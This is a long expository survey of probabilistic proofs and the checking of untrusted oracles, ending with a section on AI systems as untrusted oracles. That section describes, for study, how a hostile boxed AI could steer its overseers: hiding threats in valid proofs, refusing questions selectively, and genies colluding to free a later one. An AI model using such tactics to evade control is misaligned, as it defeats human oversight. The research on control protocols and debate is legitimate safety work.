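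Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that Easwaran's definition is either too strict or unfair. If every reader must end up with exactly the author's argument, many ordinary proofs fail too. One reader will check "3/10 < 4/13" by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals, and both methods are acceptable. If readers may fill such gaps in their own way, but only by deduction, the definition favours deduction from the start. Jackson would let readers draw their own random numbers, since the author's draws are a matter of history and not part of the mathematics. An author could then write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, as anyone can verify with Rabin's test, and readers could convince themselves without trusting anyone.

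Easwaran had anticipated this move. He thinks each reader who reruns the test gathers new evidence, as in a repeated experiment, rather than receiving the author's argument. Fallis replied to him in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, which first appeared in 2011. Fallis agrees that the community's goals matter but argues that transferability still does not explain why mathematicians reject random evidence completely.

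Jackson has the better case on prime numbers, because anyone with a computer can repeat the test. But if only an oracle can prove a claim, a reader who wants her own evidence has to question the oracle, so the argument transfers to her only while the oracle is available and willing to answer.

### Lottery tickets

Hamami (2022), in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a different reason for rejecting random proofs. Suppose someone knows that n is prime because it survived Rabin's test. Since she also knows that primes have no witnesses, she can deduce that no number below n is a witness, including those she never tried. But drawing a number to see whether it is a witness is a kind of lottery, in which the witnesses are the winning tickets, and most philosophers deny that anyone can know a ticket will lose merely because its chances are poor. Hamami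 concludes that she does not know that n is prime, only that it very probably is.

For example, someone who tested 91 and happened to draw 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22 would wrongly deduce that 2 is not a witness.

An obvious objection is that this lottery may have no winning ticket. Hamami answers with Keith DeRose's example of a billionaire who gives numbered tickets to a million people and then draws one of 100 million numbers. Probably nobody has won, yet a ticket holder does not seem to know that she has lost.

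A stronger objection comes from the *tracking* view of knowledge, on which a belief can count as knowledge if the believer would very probably not hold it if it were false. A belief that a number is prime meets this condition when it rests on Rabin's test, because the test would almost certainly have exposed a composite number. A lottery ticket holder's belief that she will lose does not, because she would expect to lose even if she held the winning ticket. Hamami agrees that the test is better than a lottery in this respect. But if people also know whatever they deduce from what they know, someone who ran the test once could know by deduction that she had not been unlucky in the random numbers it used, which he finds absurd.

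The same deduction seems to apply to long proofs. Someone who knows a theorem from a published proof could infer that this proof is not one of those that lead to a false conclusion. Martin Smith's account of justification, which Hamami discusses, suggests a difference between proofs and Rabin's test. On this account, if a justified belief turns out to be false, something abnormal must have happened that needs explaining. A proof that leads from true premises to a false theorem contains a mistake that explains the result, whereas a composite number may pass Rabin's test with no explanation except bad luck.

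Hamami limits his conclusion to knowledge and allows that a random test may justify belief or acceptance. A checker has to decide whether to accept a claim and act on it, so his argument gives little reason to reject a claim because the test has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of error. At most, it follows that the checker should describe the claim as very probably true rather than as known.

### How mathematicians become convinced

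Easwaran's account gives great weight to checking things for oneself. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, collects surveys and experiments showing that mathematicians often also rely on where an argument was published and who wrote it. Of 118 research mathematicians, 72 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it, and 83 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof in a journal because they trusted its author. In an experiment with 190 mathematicians, the half who were told that an argument came from a textbook by the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it 17 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, than those who were not told the author. The effect disappeared for deductive proofs, although the proofs tested were fairly simple.

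Examples persuade mathematicians too. Of 97 mathematicians, 26 said they had at some point become convinced of a claim in their own work because it held in many cases. Of 54 experienced referees, 43 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to test a doubtful step on one or more carefully chosen examples and then read on. Mathematicians also disagree about which proofs are valid. Of 109 who read a short argument from elementary calculus, 29 accepted it, and 24 of those still did after reading a criticism of the disputed step.

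Much of this evidence is self-reported by mathematicians, and none of these studies asked about random tests. Easwaran claims only that an expert *could* check a proof unaided, so the figures do not refute that claim. But they do make it hard to argue that mathematicians reject random tests because only deduction convinces them. Weber and colleagues distinguish being convinced of a claim from recognising it as a theorem. Most mathematicians believe that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which computers have confirmed up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but they still call it Goldbach's conjecture because no one has proved it.

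### What a recorded interrogation is worth

Easwaran's point about trust also applies to an oracle. Suppose the crowd films its interrogation of the chessmaster and shows the film to a stranger. The stranger can check every calculation, but he can't tell whether the chessmaster knew the questions beforehand. In the sum-check protocol, an oracle that has the next random number in advance can send a false polynomial that passes the verifier's checks. The film should therefore convince only someone who knows that the questions were unpredictable, usually the person who chose them. By contrast, a certificate convinces anyone who tests it, regardless of who supplied it.

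A crowd can share this assurance if everyone takes part. After the oracle has sent its polynomial, each person secretly writes down a number from 0 to 100, and they all reveal their numbers at once. The question is the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by 101. If at least one person chose at random and independently of the others, the remainder is random, so each person needs to trust only her own choice. People who were not there still have to trust someone who was. Using a hash to choose the questions would make the record convincing to them too, but only with computational soundness.

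Cryptographers have found a use for records that convince nobody else. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in their 1985 paper on interactive proofs. Suppose a host claims that she can seat her guests at three tables without putting enemies together, but wants to keep the plan secret. She and a doubtful guest repeat these steps many times:

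1. The host shuffles the names of the three tables, writes each guest's table on a card, and seals the cards in envelopes marked with the guests' names.
2. The doubtful guest picks a pair of enemies at random.
3. The host opens those two envelopes, and the guest checks that they name two different tables.

If no plan exists, the cards must put at least one pair of enemies at the same table. With 100 pairs of enemies, the guest has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the host each round, so the host's chance of surviving 2,000 rounds is at most about 2 in a billion. If the host has a plan, the guest sees only two different table names each round. The host shuffles the names before every round, so the guest cannot combine them into a plan.

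The guest learns nothing else, because a host who has no plan could make a film that looks exactly like a film of honest rounds. If she knows which pair the guest will pick, she can put two different table names, chosen at random, in those two envelopes and leave the others blank. If she does not know the pair, she can guess it and cut every round in which she guessed wrong. The film therefore cannot reveal a plan, nor can it convince a stranger that there is one. The guest is convinced because she knows that she picked each pair after the host had sealed the envelopes.

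Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1986 that every NP claim has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption is possible. Their proofs use encrypted messages in place of the envelopes.

Zero knowledge requires that a forger could efficiently produce a fake conversation indistinguishable from a real one. Someone who knows the questions in advance can easily write a sum-check conversation that passes, but that is not enough, because an honest oracle's messages contain enormous sums that the checker presumably could not have computed alone.

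### The chance that an accepted claim is false

Even the person who chose the questions can misread the result. Soundness error limits the chance that a false claim passes, but the chance that a claim is false once it has passed also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the check, and ε the soundness error. If an honest oracle always succeeds with a true claim, Bayes' rule gives

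Pr[false, given that it passed] ≤ ε(1 − p) / (p + ε(1 − p)).

Suppose that only one claim in a million is true, and that the check accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. Out of a million claims, the true one passes, along with an average of up to 0.95 false ones. An accepted claim therefore has up to a 49 per cent chance of being false. With an error probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that chance is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

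| Chance that the claim is true before the check | Chance that it is false after passing, error 2⁻²⁰ | Error 2⁻⁴⁰ | Error 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 in a million | 49% | 1 in a million | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 1 in a trillion | over 99.9% | 48% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A checker needs about one more round of a protocol with error 1/2 to be equally sure of a claim that is half as plausible. Easwaran makes the same point about primes, where the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the number being prime. About one in 115 odd numbers of 100 digits is prime. A composite number has less than a one in a million chance of passing the test for ten random choices of b, but a randomly picked odd number of this size that passes could still be composite with a probability of up to about 1 in 9,200. The actual probability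 is far lower, because most composite numbers have many more witnesses than Rabin's theorem guarantees.

The protocol does not measure how plausible a claim was before the check. If the oracle chooses which claims to make, the checker has reason to assign them a low initial probability. With a 2⁻²⁰ chance of error, that probability can be low enough that a claim is still probably false after it passes. With a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, even a claim with an initial probability of one in a trillion is almost certainly true once it passes.

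Easwaran uses the probability that n is prime to describe a person's degree of confidence, even though the axioms already settle whether it is. He notes that under standard probability theory, anyone who is sure of the axioms must also be sure of every theorem. Haim Gaifman has proposed avoiding this by assigning probabilities only to a limited set of statements, such as those short enough for the person to grasp. Easwaran would say that a number is "probably a prime" and objects when mathematicians call it "a probable prime", because being probable is not a mathematical property of a number.

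Small chances of error add up when mathematicians build one result on another, but the total hardly matters if each chance is negligible. If a checker tests a million claims, each with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of error, the chance that it accepts even one false claim is at most a million times 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

### Faults that both standards share

A certificate has a soundness error of zero, but relying on it still requires a working computer, a program without serious bugs, and a correct statement of the claim. The theorem behind the test, whether Pratt's or Rabin's, could also contain a mistake. Let f be the chance that faults like these lead to a false claim being accepted. The total chance of accepting a false claim is at most f with a certificate and f + ε with an interrogation. If f were as low as one in a trillion, an ε of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would increase the total by less than one part in 10¹⁸.

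This comparison assumes that f is the same in both cases, which may not be true. Unlike a certificate, an interrogation also needs good random numbers. But a certificate may take much longer to check, which gives the hardware more time to fail.

The mailing-list post *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains that if a random electrical fluctuation makes a proof-checking program accept a bad proof, running the program again almost removes the danger. But if the cause is systematic, the program will accept the bad proof every time. A dishonest oracle can search for such a flaw and, once it finds one, succeed every time, even if the flaw would rarely matter in ordinary use. Checking the proof with a second, independently written program gives some protection.

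A second program does not help if the claim itself is stated wrongly. Suppose the crowd writes the rules of chess as a formula and forgets that stalemate is a draw. The chessmaster might then prove that White can force a win when, under the real rules, Black can escape with a stalemate. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, whether he answered random questions or supplied a certificate (if a short enough one exists), because the formula describes a different game.

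## Oracles that claim to answer uncomputable questions, 1958 to 2020

Apart from the halting claims that entangled oracles can prove, a computer could settle every claim so far given enough time. Someone might also present an oracle that supposedly answers questions no computer can settle. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule this out, and suggested that the device might come from extraterrestrial visitors. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) take up his question and ask how to test such a device when nobody can look inside it.

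The usual example of an uncomputable question is whether a given program will eventually stop, which is known as the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. An oracle that always answers it correctly is called a *halting oracle*.

The checker can confirm that a program halts by running it. If the oracle says that a program never halts, running it could prove the oracle wrong but never right. Some of these claims are easy to confirm in other ways, such as when the program's only instruction is to start again. But no system of certificates, even one that allows certificates of any length, covers every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could run any program while also trying every possible certificate, shortest first. Eventually the program would stop or a certificate would pass, which would solve the halting problem.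 Theorists have proved that such a system is impossible, but they only conjecture that some formulas without solutions have no short certificates.

Even a proof that a program halts can be unmanageably long. Leitsch and colleagues show that in any proof system for an undecidable set of claims, no computable function of a claim's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. They suggest testing the device on problems whose answers people have already proved. A wrong answer would show that the device was not a halting oracle. Correct answers that took no longer for problems with difficult proofs would suggest that it was not searching for proofs, but would not show that it was a halting oracle.

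Davis returned to the subject in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), pointing out that any finite run of outputs could be the start of either a computable sequence or an uncomputable one. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worries that this kind of argument would also count against ordinary computers, since nobody can test one on every multiplication, yet people believe that it multiplies.

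### Randomness when time is unlimited

Random questions greatly extended what a checker with limited time could verify, but they do not do the same for a checker with no time limit.

*On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005) defines acceptance for a checker that tosses fair coins and exchanges single symbols with one oracle. The checker's probability of accepting is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that it accepts within k steps. For some ε below 1/2, it must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε when the oracle is honest, and a false claim with probability at most ε whatever the oracle answers. The checker may run forever on a false claim, because a run that never halts does not count as accepting.

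Suppose the claim is true. Because the limit is above 1/2, there is some finite k for which the checker accepts within k steps with probability above 1/2. In k steps it can send at most k symbols, so only the oracle's replies to series of up to k symbols matter, and these can be listed in a finite table. If both parties use only 0 and 1, there are 14 such series for k = 3, and so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible tables.

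A computer can test a table by running the checker on all 2ᵏ sequences of coin tosses and counting how many make it accept. It can go through every table for k = 1, then for k = 2, and so on, until it finds one that makes the checker accept more than half the time. The search succeeds if the claim is true, but no such table exists for a false claim, because an oracle could use one to exceed the limit ε.

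The table is therefore a certificate that no false claim can have. It covers every possible sequence of tosses, unlike the record of one lucky conversation. But for k = 100 it has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, so a checker with limited time could not use it.

With unlimited time, then, one oracle can prove exactly the same claims with high confidence as with certainty. These claims make up the class RE, the claims that a computer can confirm given enough time. De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues (1956), in *Computability by probabilistic machines*, had already shown that coin tosses do not let a machine working alone list any set that an ordinary program cannot.

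Suppose the checker must also reject every false claim with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the oracle does. Condon and Lipton point out that the checker can then handle only decidable claims, which a computer could settle without an oracle. To settle one, the computer looks for a table that leads to acceptance more than half the time, as before. It also looks for a number k such that *every* table leads to rejection within k steps more than half the time. A true claim has no such k, because the honest oracle's table would be an exception.

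For any false claim, there must be a number k such that every table leads to rejection within k steps with probability above 1/2. Otherwise, for every k, some table would keep that probability at or below 1/2. There are only finitely many tables of each size, and cutting a larger one short gives a smaller one with the same property. By König's lemma, there would then be an endless series of such tables, each extending the one before, which together form a complete strategy. An oracle using this strategy would make the checker reject with probability at most 1/2, which contradicts the requirement.

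This argument fails if the oracle can send any whole number in a single step, because it then has infinitely many possible replies. Such an oracle could state how many steps a program takes to halt. The checker would run the program for only that many steps, so it could confirm halting claims with certainty and would always stop.

If a checker can confirm a true claim in these ways, a computer with enough time could also find the replies that convince the checker. The extraterrestrial visitors could therefore prove under interrogation that a particular program halts, but not that they have a halting oracle.

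### Coins that save memory and coins that hold answers

Randomness can still help a checker that has unlimited time but very little memory. Condon and Lipton prove that a checker can confirm any claim in RE with a fixed amount of memory, however long the claim, if it hides its coin tosses from the oracle and need not stop on false claims.

The oracle repeatedly sends a record of the program's run on a simple machine that stores its data in two counters. The checker must confirm that the counters change correctly from one step to the next, although they may hold numbers far too large for it to remember. Suppose two stretches of the record, with i and j marks, should have equal length. As the marks arrive, the checker tosses four series of coins, of lengths 2i, 2j, i + j and i + j, and remembers only whether each series has been all heads so far. "Double" wins if at least one of the series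 of lengths 2i and 2j is all heads and neither series of length i + j is. "Sum" wins if at least one series of length i + j is all heads and neither of the other two is.

If i = j, all four series have the same length, so double and sum are equally likely to win. If i = 3 and j = 13, double has about a 1 in 64 chance of winning, while sum has about a 1 in 32,768 chance. The checker also compares the remainders when i and j are divided by a fixed number p, so in any false pair that passes this comparison, i and j differ by at least p.

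To win a whole record, double or sum has to win every comparison in it. The checker asks for new copies of the record until either double or sum has won q times, and rejects if double reaches q wins before sum has won at all. With p = 40 and q = 20, it rejects a true claim about once in a million and accepts a false one at most about once in 27 billion. A lying oracle can also send a record that never ends, but then the checker never accepts.

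Condon's survey *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* includes a result about a checker that has fixed memory and must reject false claims with high probability. Two oracles that cannot communicate with each other can prove exactly the decidable claims to such a checker.

All of this assumes fair coins. Dimitrijevs and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verification of all languages*, show that for *any* set of claims, however uncomputable, there is a biased coin that lets a checker verify them. In binary, the coin's probability of landing heads is

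0.x₁01x₂01x₃01…,

where xₖ is 1 if the kth claim is true and 0 if it is false. After 64ᵏ tosses, the number of heads reveals xₖ with probability at least 3/4. For the tenth claim this takes more than 10¹⁸ tosses. The answers come from the coin, and an oracle only helps the checker use less memory. A checker would have to trust such a coin just as it would trust a black box.

### Making the oracle name a number

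An ordinary halting oracle answers only "halts" or "never halts". If it falsely answers "halts", the checker may wait forever without detecting the error. A *constructive halting oracle* answers either "never" or a number n of steps within which the program must halt.

A checker can expose any wrong answer of this kind by running the program. If the oracle answers "never" for a program that halts, the checker will eventually see it halt. If the oracle gives a number that is too small, or any number for a program that never halts, the checker will see that the program is still running after that many steps. The hypothesis that a device is a constructive halting oracle is therefore *falsifiable* in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, because if it is false, some finite observation will show this, although no finite number of correct answers can confirm it.

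The same approach works for harder questions. The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies claims by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every", as the polynomial hierarchy does, but here the variables range over all whole numbers. An example is the claim that a program P halts on every input:

for every input x there is a number y such that P halts on x within y steps.

Even a black box for the halting problem would not let a program decide all claims of this form.

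The checker can make the oracle defend its answer in a game. Suppose the claim is that a program P halts on every input. If the oracle says the claim is true, the checker chooses an input x, the oracle must reply with a number y, and the checker runs P on x for y steps to see whether it halts. If the oracle says the claim is false, it must name an input x on which P supposedly never halts, and the checker tries to find a y for which P halts on x within y steps. Claims with more alternations between "for all" and "there exists" take more turns, but the game always ends with a calculation that the checker can do.

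An oracle that defends the wrong side can always be beaten, since there is a good reply to each of its moves. The checker may not know these replies, but it can replay the game with every possible series of moves. Unlike the crowd in the chess story, it has unlimited time, so it eventually finds a series that exposes the oracle.

The oracle must not change its moves between games. Suppose P halts on every input x after exactly x steps, but the oracle falsely claims that P runs forever on some input. If the oracle must stick to one input, such as a million, the checker disproves the claim by running P for a million steps. If the oracle could name a larger input each time the checker restarted with a longer time limit, it might never lose.

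### Digits without end

A real device has to send an arbitrary whole number digit by digit, so a lying oracle can keep sending digits forever. The checker then never receives the complete number and cannot run the program for that many steps.

A deadline would not solve this. The time a program takes to halt has no computable limit, so any deadline the checker could calculate in advance would be too short for some honest answers. Asking the oracle to announce the number of digits first would not help, because that number has no computable limit either.

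The liar's answers can even be consistent with the usual axioms for whole numbers, known as *Peano arithmetic*. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in these axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove this. The search therefore halts in some *non-standard models*, which satisfy all the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. The number of steps it takes is one of these extra numbers. An oracle that answered according to such a model would say that the search halts. If asked for the number of steps, it would send digits without end. Nobody who reasoned only from Peano arithmetic could tell it from a genuine halting oracle.

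The problem goes beyond halting. If a program can test, in the long run, a complete hypothesis about a device's behaviour, that behaviour must be computable. An incomplete hypothesis, which leaves some answers open, can be testable without describing a computable device. One example is the hypothesis that a device behaves like a halting oracle in *some* model of Peano arithmetic.

### Arbitration oracles

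This leaves room for a kind of oracle that answers only 0 or 1 and still does something no computer can do. Take programs that output 0, output 1 or never halt. An *arbitration oracle*, a name that dates from 2020, must give an answer for every such program:

- if the program outputs 0, the answer must be 0;
- if the program outputs 1, the answer must be 1;
- if the program never halts, either answer will do.

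Any device that is not an arbitration oracle gives the wrong answer for some program that halts. The checker can run that program and compare its output with the device's answer. The checker never has to wait for a long number, so the hypothesis that a device is an arbitration oracle is falsifiable even when messages arrive bit by bit.

No computer can be an arbitration oracle. Suppose a program Q could act as one. Let N be a program that gives its own text to Q, then outputs 1 if Q answers 0 and outputs 0 if Q answers 1. By a standard theorem, a program can refer to its own text in this way. Since Q always answers, N always halts, and its output is the opposite of Q's answer, so Q is wrong about N.

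The proof also gives the checker a way to look for impostors. The checker can list every possible program Q, write the matching N for each, and ask the device about all of them while running them side by side. A device that behaves like some program Q gives the wrong answer about that program's N, so the checker eventually catches every computable impostor. But the list is infinite, so a device that has passed every test so far might still be an impostor.

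A program with a black box for the halting problem can act as an arbitration oracle. It checks whether the given program halts, runs it to get the output if it does, and answers 0 if it does not. But *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no single program can solve the halting problem with every arbitration oracle, and credits an earlier proof to Andrew Drucker. "Consistent guessing" is Scott Aaronson's name for an arbitration oracle's task.

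### Why nothing stronger is falsifiable

An impostor with access to an arbitration oracle can imitate a device with a stronger property, such as a halting oracle, well enough that no proof from Peano arithmetic will reveal the difference.

The impostor starts by accepting the axioms and the assumption that the device has the claimed property. It goes through all statements about numbers and the device's answers, one at a time. For each statement, it writes a program that searches for a proof or disproof from everything accepted so far. The program outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. The impostor asks the arbitration oracle about this program, then accepts the statement if the answer is 1 and its negation if the answer is 0.

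If the statement has a proof or a disproof, the arbitration oracle gives the right answer. If it has neither, the impostor can add either the statement or its negation without creating a contradiction. So if the starting assumptions are consistent, the impostor's commitments stay consistent. When the checker questions the device, the impostor answers according to these commitments. No finite set of its answers contradicts the axioms together with the claimed property, so the checker can never prove that the device lacks that property.

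A checker with stronger axioms could expose some of these impostors. For example, if its axioms imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it would catch an impostor that says the search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic halts. But the same construction could then produce another impostor from the stronger axioms.

A checker that has its own trusted arbitration oracle, a black box independent of the oracle being tested, can expose some impostors but cannot count on doing so. Suppose the checker asks its black box about a program that outputs 1 if it finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and otherwise never halts. If the axioms are consistent, the black box may answer either 0 or 1. If it answers 0, the checker can conclude that the program never outputs 1, which exposes an impostor that says the search halts, but if it answers 1, the checker learns nothing. An impostor that controlled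 both devices could make their answers agree and escape detection.

### Probability and falsification

A checker that cannot prove or refute a hypothesis may still find evidence about it. Chow imagines asking a supposed halting oracle whether a search for a contradiction in set theory, with an added axiom about an enormous infinite set, would ever halt. If the machine prints "No", this might make a person more confident that the axioms are consistent or that the machine is genuine, or it might do neither.

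The answer "No" can raise a person's confidence both that the machine is genuine and that the axioms are consistent. Suppose the person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is genuine and, independently, a 90 per cent chance that the axioms are consistent. If an impostor would print "No" half the time, seeing "No" raises the first chance to 64 per cent and the second to 96 per cent. If an impostor would always print "No", because most people expect that answer, the chance that the machine is genuine falls slightly, to 47 per cent.

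Simplicity could also count in favour of a genuine halting oracle, because "this device is a halting oracle" is a simpler explanation than "this device uses an arbitration oracle to imitate a halting oracle". *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical model of learning, favours simpler explanations by halving a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit in its description. In a version that allows uncomputable hypotheses, the genuine halting oracle gets more weight, but only by a constant factor, because a program of fixed length can describe the imitation.

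If the imitation takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a person who accepted this way of assigning weights would be almost certain that the device was genuine. But this confidence comes from the initial weights. Further answers that fit both hypotheses do not increase it, unlike further rounds of an interrogation.

Shifting probability from one hypothesis to another in this way differs from falsifying a hypothesis, which requires an observation that contradicts it. It also differs from a statistical significance test, which rejects a hypothesis if the results would be too improbable under it. An imitation that never gives a contradictory answer may become less credible because it is more complicated, without being falsified.

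## AI systems as untrusted oracles, 2010 to 2026

No computer program can be a halting oracle, but a program might still be far better than any person at finding proofs, designs or plans. If its users could not rule out that it would deceive them, they would be in the same position as someone checking an untrusted oracle's answers. In the 2010 forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, asked how people could benefit from an AI system much more intelligent than they were and intent on destroying them.

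Christiano pictures the AI as a genie in a bottle. Everything the genie sends goes through a filter, a simple program that the genie's owners trust. The owners ask only for things the filter can test, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Letting every valid proof out would still be dangerous, because a valid proof could contain a threat, or a message that tricked its readers into giving the genie more influence. Perfect soundness keeps out false claims but doesn't remove this danger, because a true claim can have many valid proofs and the genie picks which one to send.

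The filter therefore withholds the proof and sends the owners only a single bit, indicating whether the genie succeeded. It always sends this bit after exactly ten minutes, so the genie cannot signal through the timing of its reply.

From that bit they learn that a proof exists but not what it is, so they ask more questions, with a fresh genie for each. They ask whether there is a proof one digit long, then two, and so on until they find the shortest length. Then they ask whether a proof of that length starts with 0, and work through the remaining digits the same way. This gives them the first of the shortest proofs in numerical order, after about two questions per digit. Christiano mentions a cleverer method that adds random constraints until only one message can pass. He estimates that it would take about 80 questions to get a proof a trillion digits long.

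### What a refusal leaves open

Christiano's method works only if the genie answers whenever it can. For example, the formula "x or y" has the solutions 01, 10 and 11, where 1 stands for true, and 01 is the first in numerical order. Suppose the genie wants its owners to end up with 11. When they ask for a solution that starts with 0, it sends nothing, and they conclude that the first digit must be 1. When they ask for one that starts with 10, it sends nothing again, and they settle on 11. The genie has chosen the answer even though the filter has accepted no false claims.

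Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. The owners would destroy any genie that failed and release any that succeeded into another world, and he assumed that a genie cared about this more than anything else. Commenters replied that the genies might cooperate without communicating, each accepting its punishment so that the final proof contained something that set a later genie free. Christiano answered that genies with the preferences he had assumed would gain nothing from this. But he conceded that nobody could yet prove such a claim about a rational agent's behavior, and he later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

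The 2022 post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* relies on proofs instead of the incentives Christiano used. Its NP-Oracle resembles his filter, since a program tests the AI's certificate, discards it and releases one bit. Its IP-Oracle can also establish "no" answers, because the AI has to prove them under random questioning. To get a wrong first digit accepted in the example, the AI would have to prove that no solution of "x or y" starts with 0. It has only a negligible chance of succeeding, because 01 is a solution. If the owners accept a digit only after a proof either way, they get 01 or no answer.

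Tolerating a small chance of error therefore widens the range of claims that can be checked and also takes away the AI's choice of answer. A solution with a thousand digits needs only about a thousand checks, each with a negligible chance of error.

The AI can still refuse to answer. Silence may mean that the claim is false, that the AI cannot prove it, or that it is withholding the proof, and the checker cannot tell which. The post treats this as potentially fatal, because an AI that chose which questions to answer could steer people towards a plan of its own. Over 20 questions, it could choose from about a million patterns of answers and refusals. One remedy in the post is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible result. If people also commit to stopping at the first refusal, only 21 outcomes remain, but they may have to abandon a useful line of questions because one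 was too hard.

An answer can be unsafe even if the AI did not choose it. Christiano points out that nearly all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. If so, the first one in numerical order probably would too.

### Claims that depend on a black box

The IP-Oracle relies on sum-check, which starts from a formula. Many questions people would want to ask an AI depend on human judgment or the contents of a database, which nobody can write out as a formula. Theorists treat such sources as black boxes.

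Suppose a judge approves or rejects each of four texts, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let B be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. At the end of sum-check, the checker needs the value of a polynomial at random numbers such as 40 and 7. The simplest polynomial that matches the judge's four answers has the value, modulo 101,

32 × B(0,0) + 30 × B(0,1) + 63 × B(1,0) + 78 × B(1,1).

There is no text with the number (40, 7) to show the judge, so the checker has to ask about all four texts. If the numbers had 100 digits, it would have to ask about 2¹⁰⁰ texts.

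A different protocol would not help. Suppose some protocol lets an honest oracle prove that the judge would reject all 2¹⁰⁰ texts, even though the checker consults the judge at most a million times. If the judge instead approves exactly one text, the claim is false, but a lying oracle can send the same messages as before. The checker notices a difference only if it asks about that text. Averaged over which text the judge approves, the chance of this is at most a million divided by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. A checker that accepts the claim when it is true will therefore almost always accept it when it is false.

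Fortnow and Sipser's 1988 black box, which defeats even long interrogations, rests on this kind of reasoning. In 1994, Richard Chang and colleagues proved that such black boxes are not rare exceptions. If a black box gives random answers, then with probability one some PSPACE claims have no interactive proof.

AI gave practical meaning to these results, which had looked like a technicality about a method of proof because Shamir's theorem is true without black boxes. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it still holds when a black box is added, because the final authority on many questions is a person. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this requirement. The requirement is a rule of thumb with exceptions, since the ordinary protocols still apply to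 a task that has an exact mathematical test.

The theorem that debate reaches all of PSPACE holds with any black box, because the debaters choose only real texts and real moves, never a value such as 57 where a digit should be. For example, if Alice falsely claims that the judge rejects every text, Bob only has to name the one that the judge approves, and a single question to the judge settles the dispute.

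### Debate with a fixed number of human judgments

The debate theorem of 2018 allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocols require a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

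Their example is an AI that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having experts read a whole contract to judge one training example would be far too expensive.

One judgment can be enough even if Alice's case for her contract takes about a million steps. Each step works from a short record of the results so far. If Bob says there is a mistake, they repeatedly halve the disputed section, as in the debate about primes. Each time, Alice states what the record contains at the halfway point. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and a person judges it. For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters need time proportional to T log T and the checker needs time proportional to S log T.

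People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second group of protocols treats each human judgment as random, with a probability that depends on the question. The proof of the main theorem about these protocols has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and real people answer only the questions the checker sends them. After training, nobody judges the debates, and users rely on the first AI's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

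Brown-Cohen and colleagues name one important limitation: the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check with enough care. Even then, an efficient debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another form of debate in 2025 to deal with it.

### Doing without the second AI

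Debate assumes that the two debaters have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that real AI systems would satisfy these assumptions. Irving and colleagues had themselves noted in 2018 that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

The argument for debate is that each AI wins by exposing the other's lies, so training that rewards winning should also reward finding lies. The 2023 protocols partly address the worry that one debater may be more capable than the other, since an honest debater who can carry out the computation beats even a much more powerful liar. They do not show that training will produce an honest debater, and the theorem gives no guarantee if both AIs defend false answers.

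A single oracle avoids these assumptions, but Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan showed in 2025 that its answers cannot be checked efficiently for every computation that uses a black box, even if a dishonest oracle's computing power is limited. For example, a computation might send a million texts to a black-box judge that approves or rejects each one, then output whether the number of approvals is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the output. If the oracle alters one answer at random and otherwise follows the protocol, a checker that sends 200 of the texts to the judge has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the altered answer.

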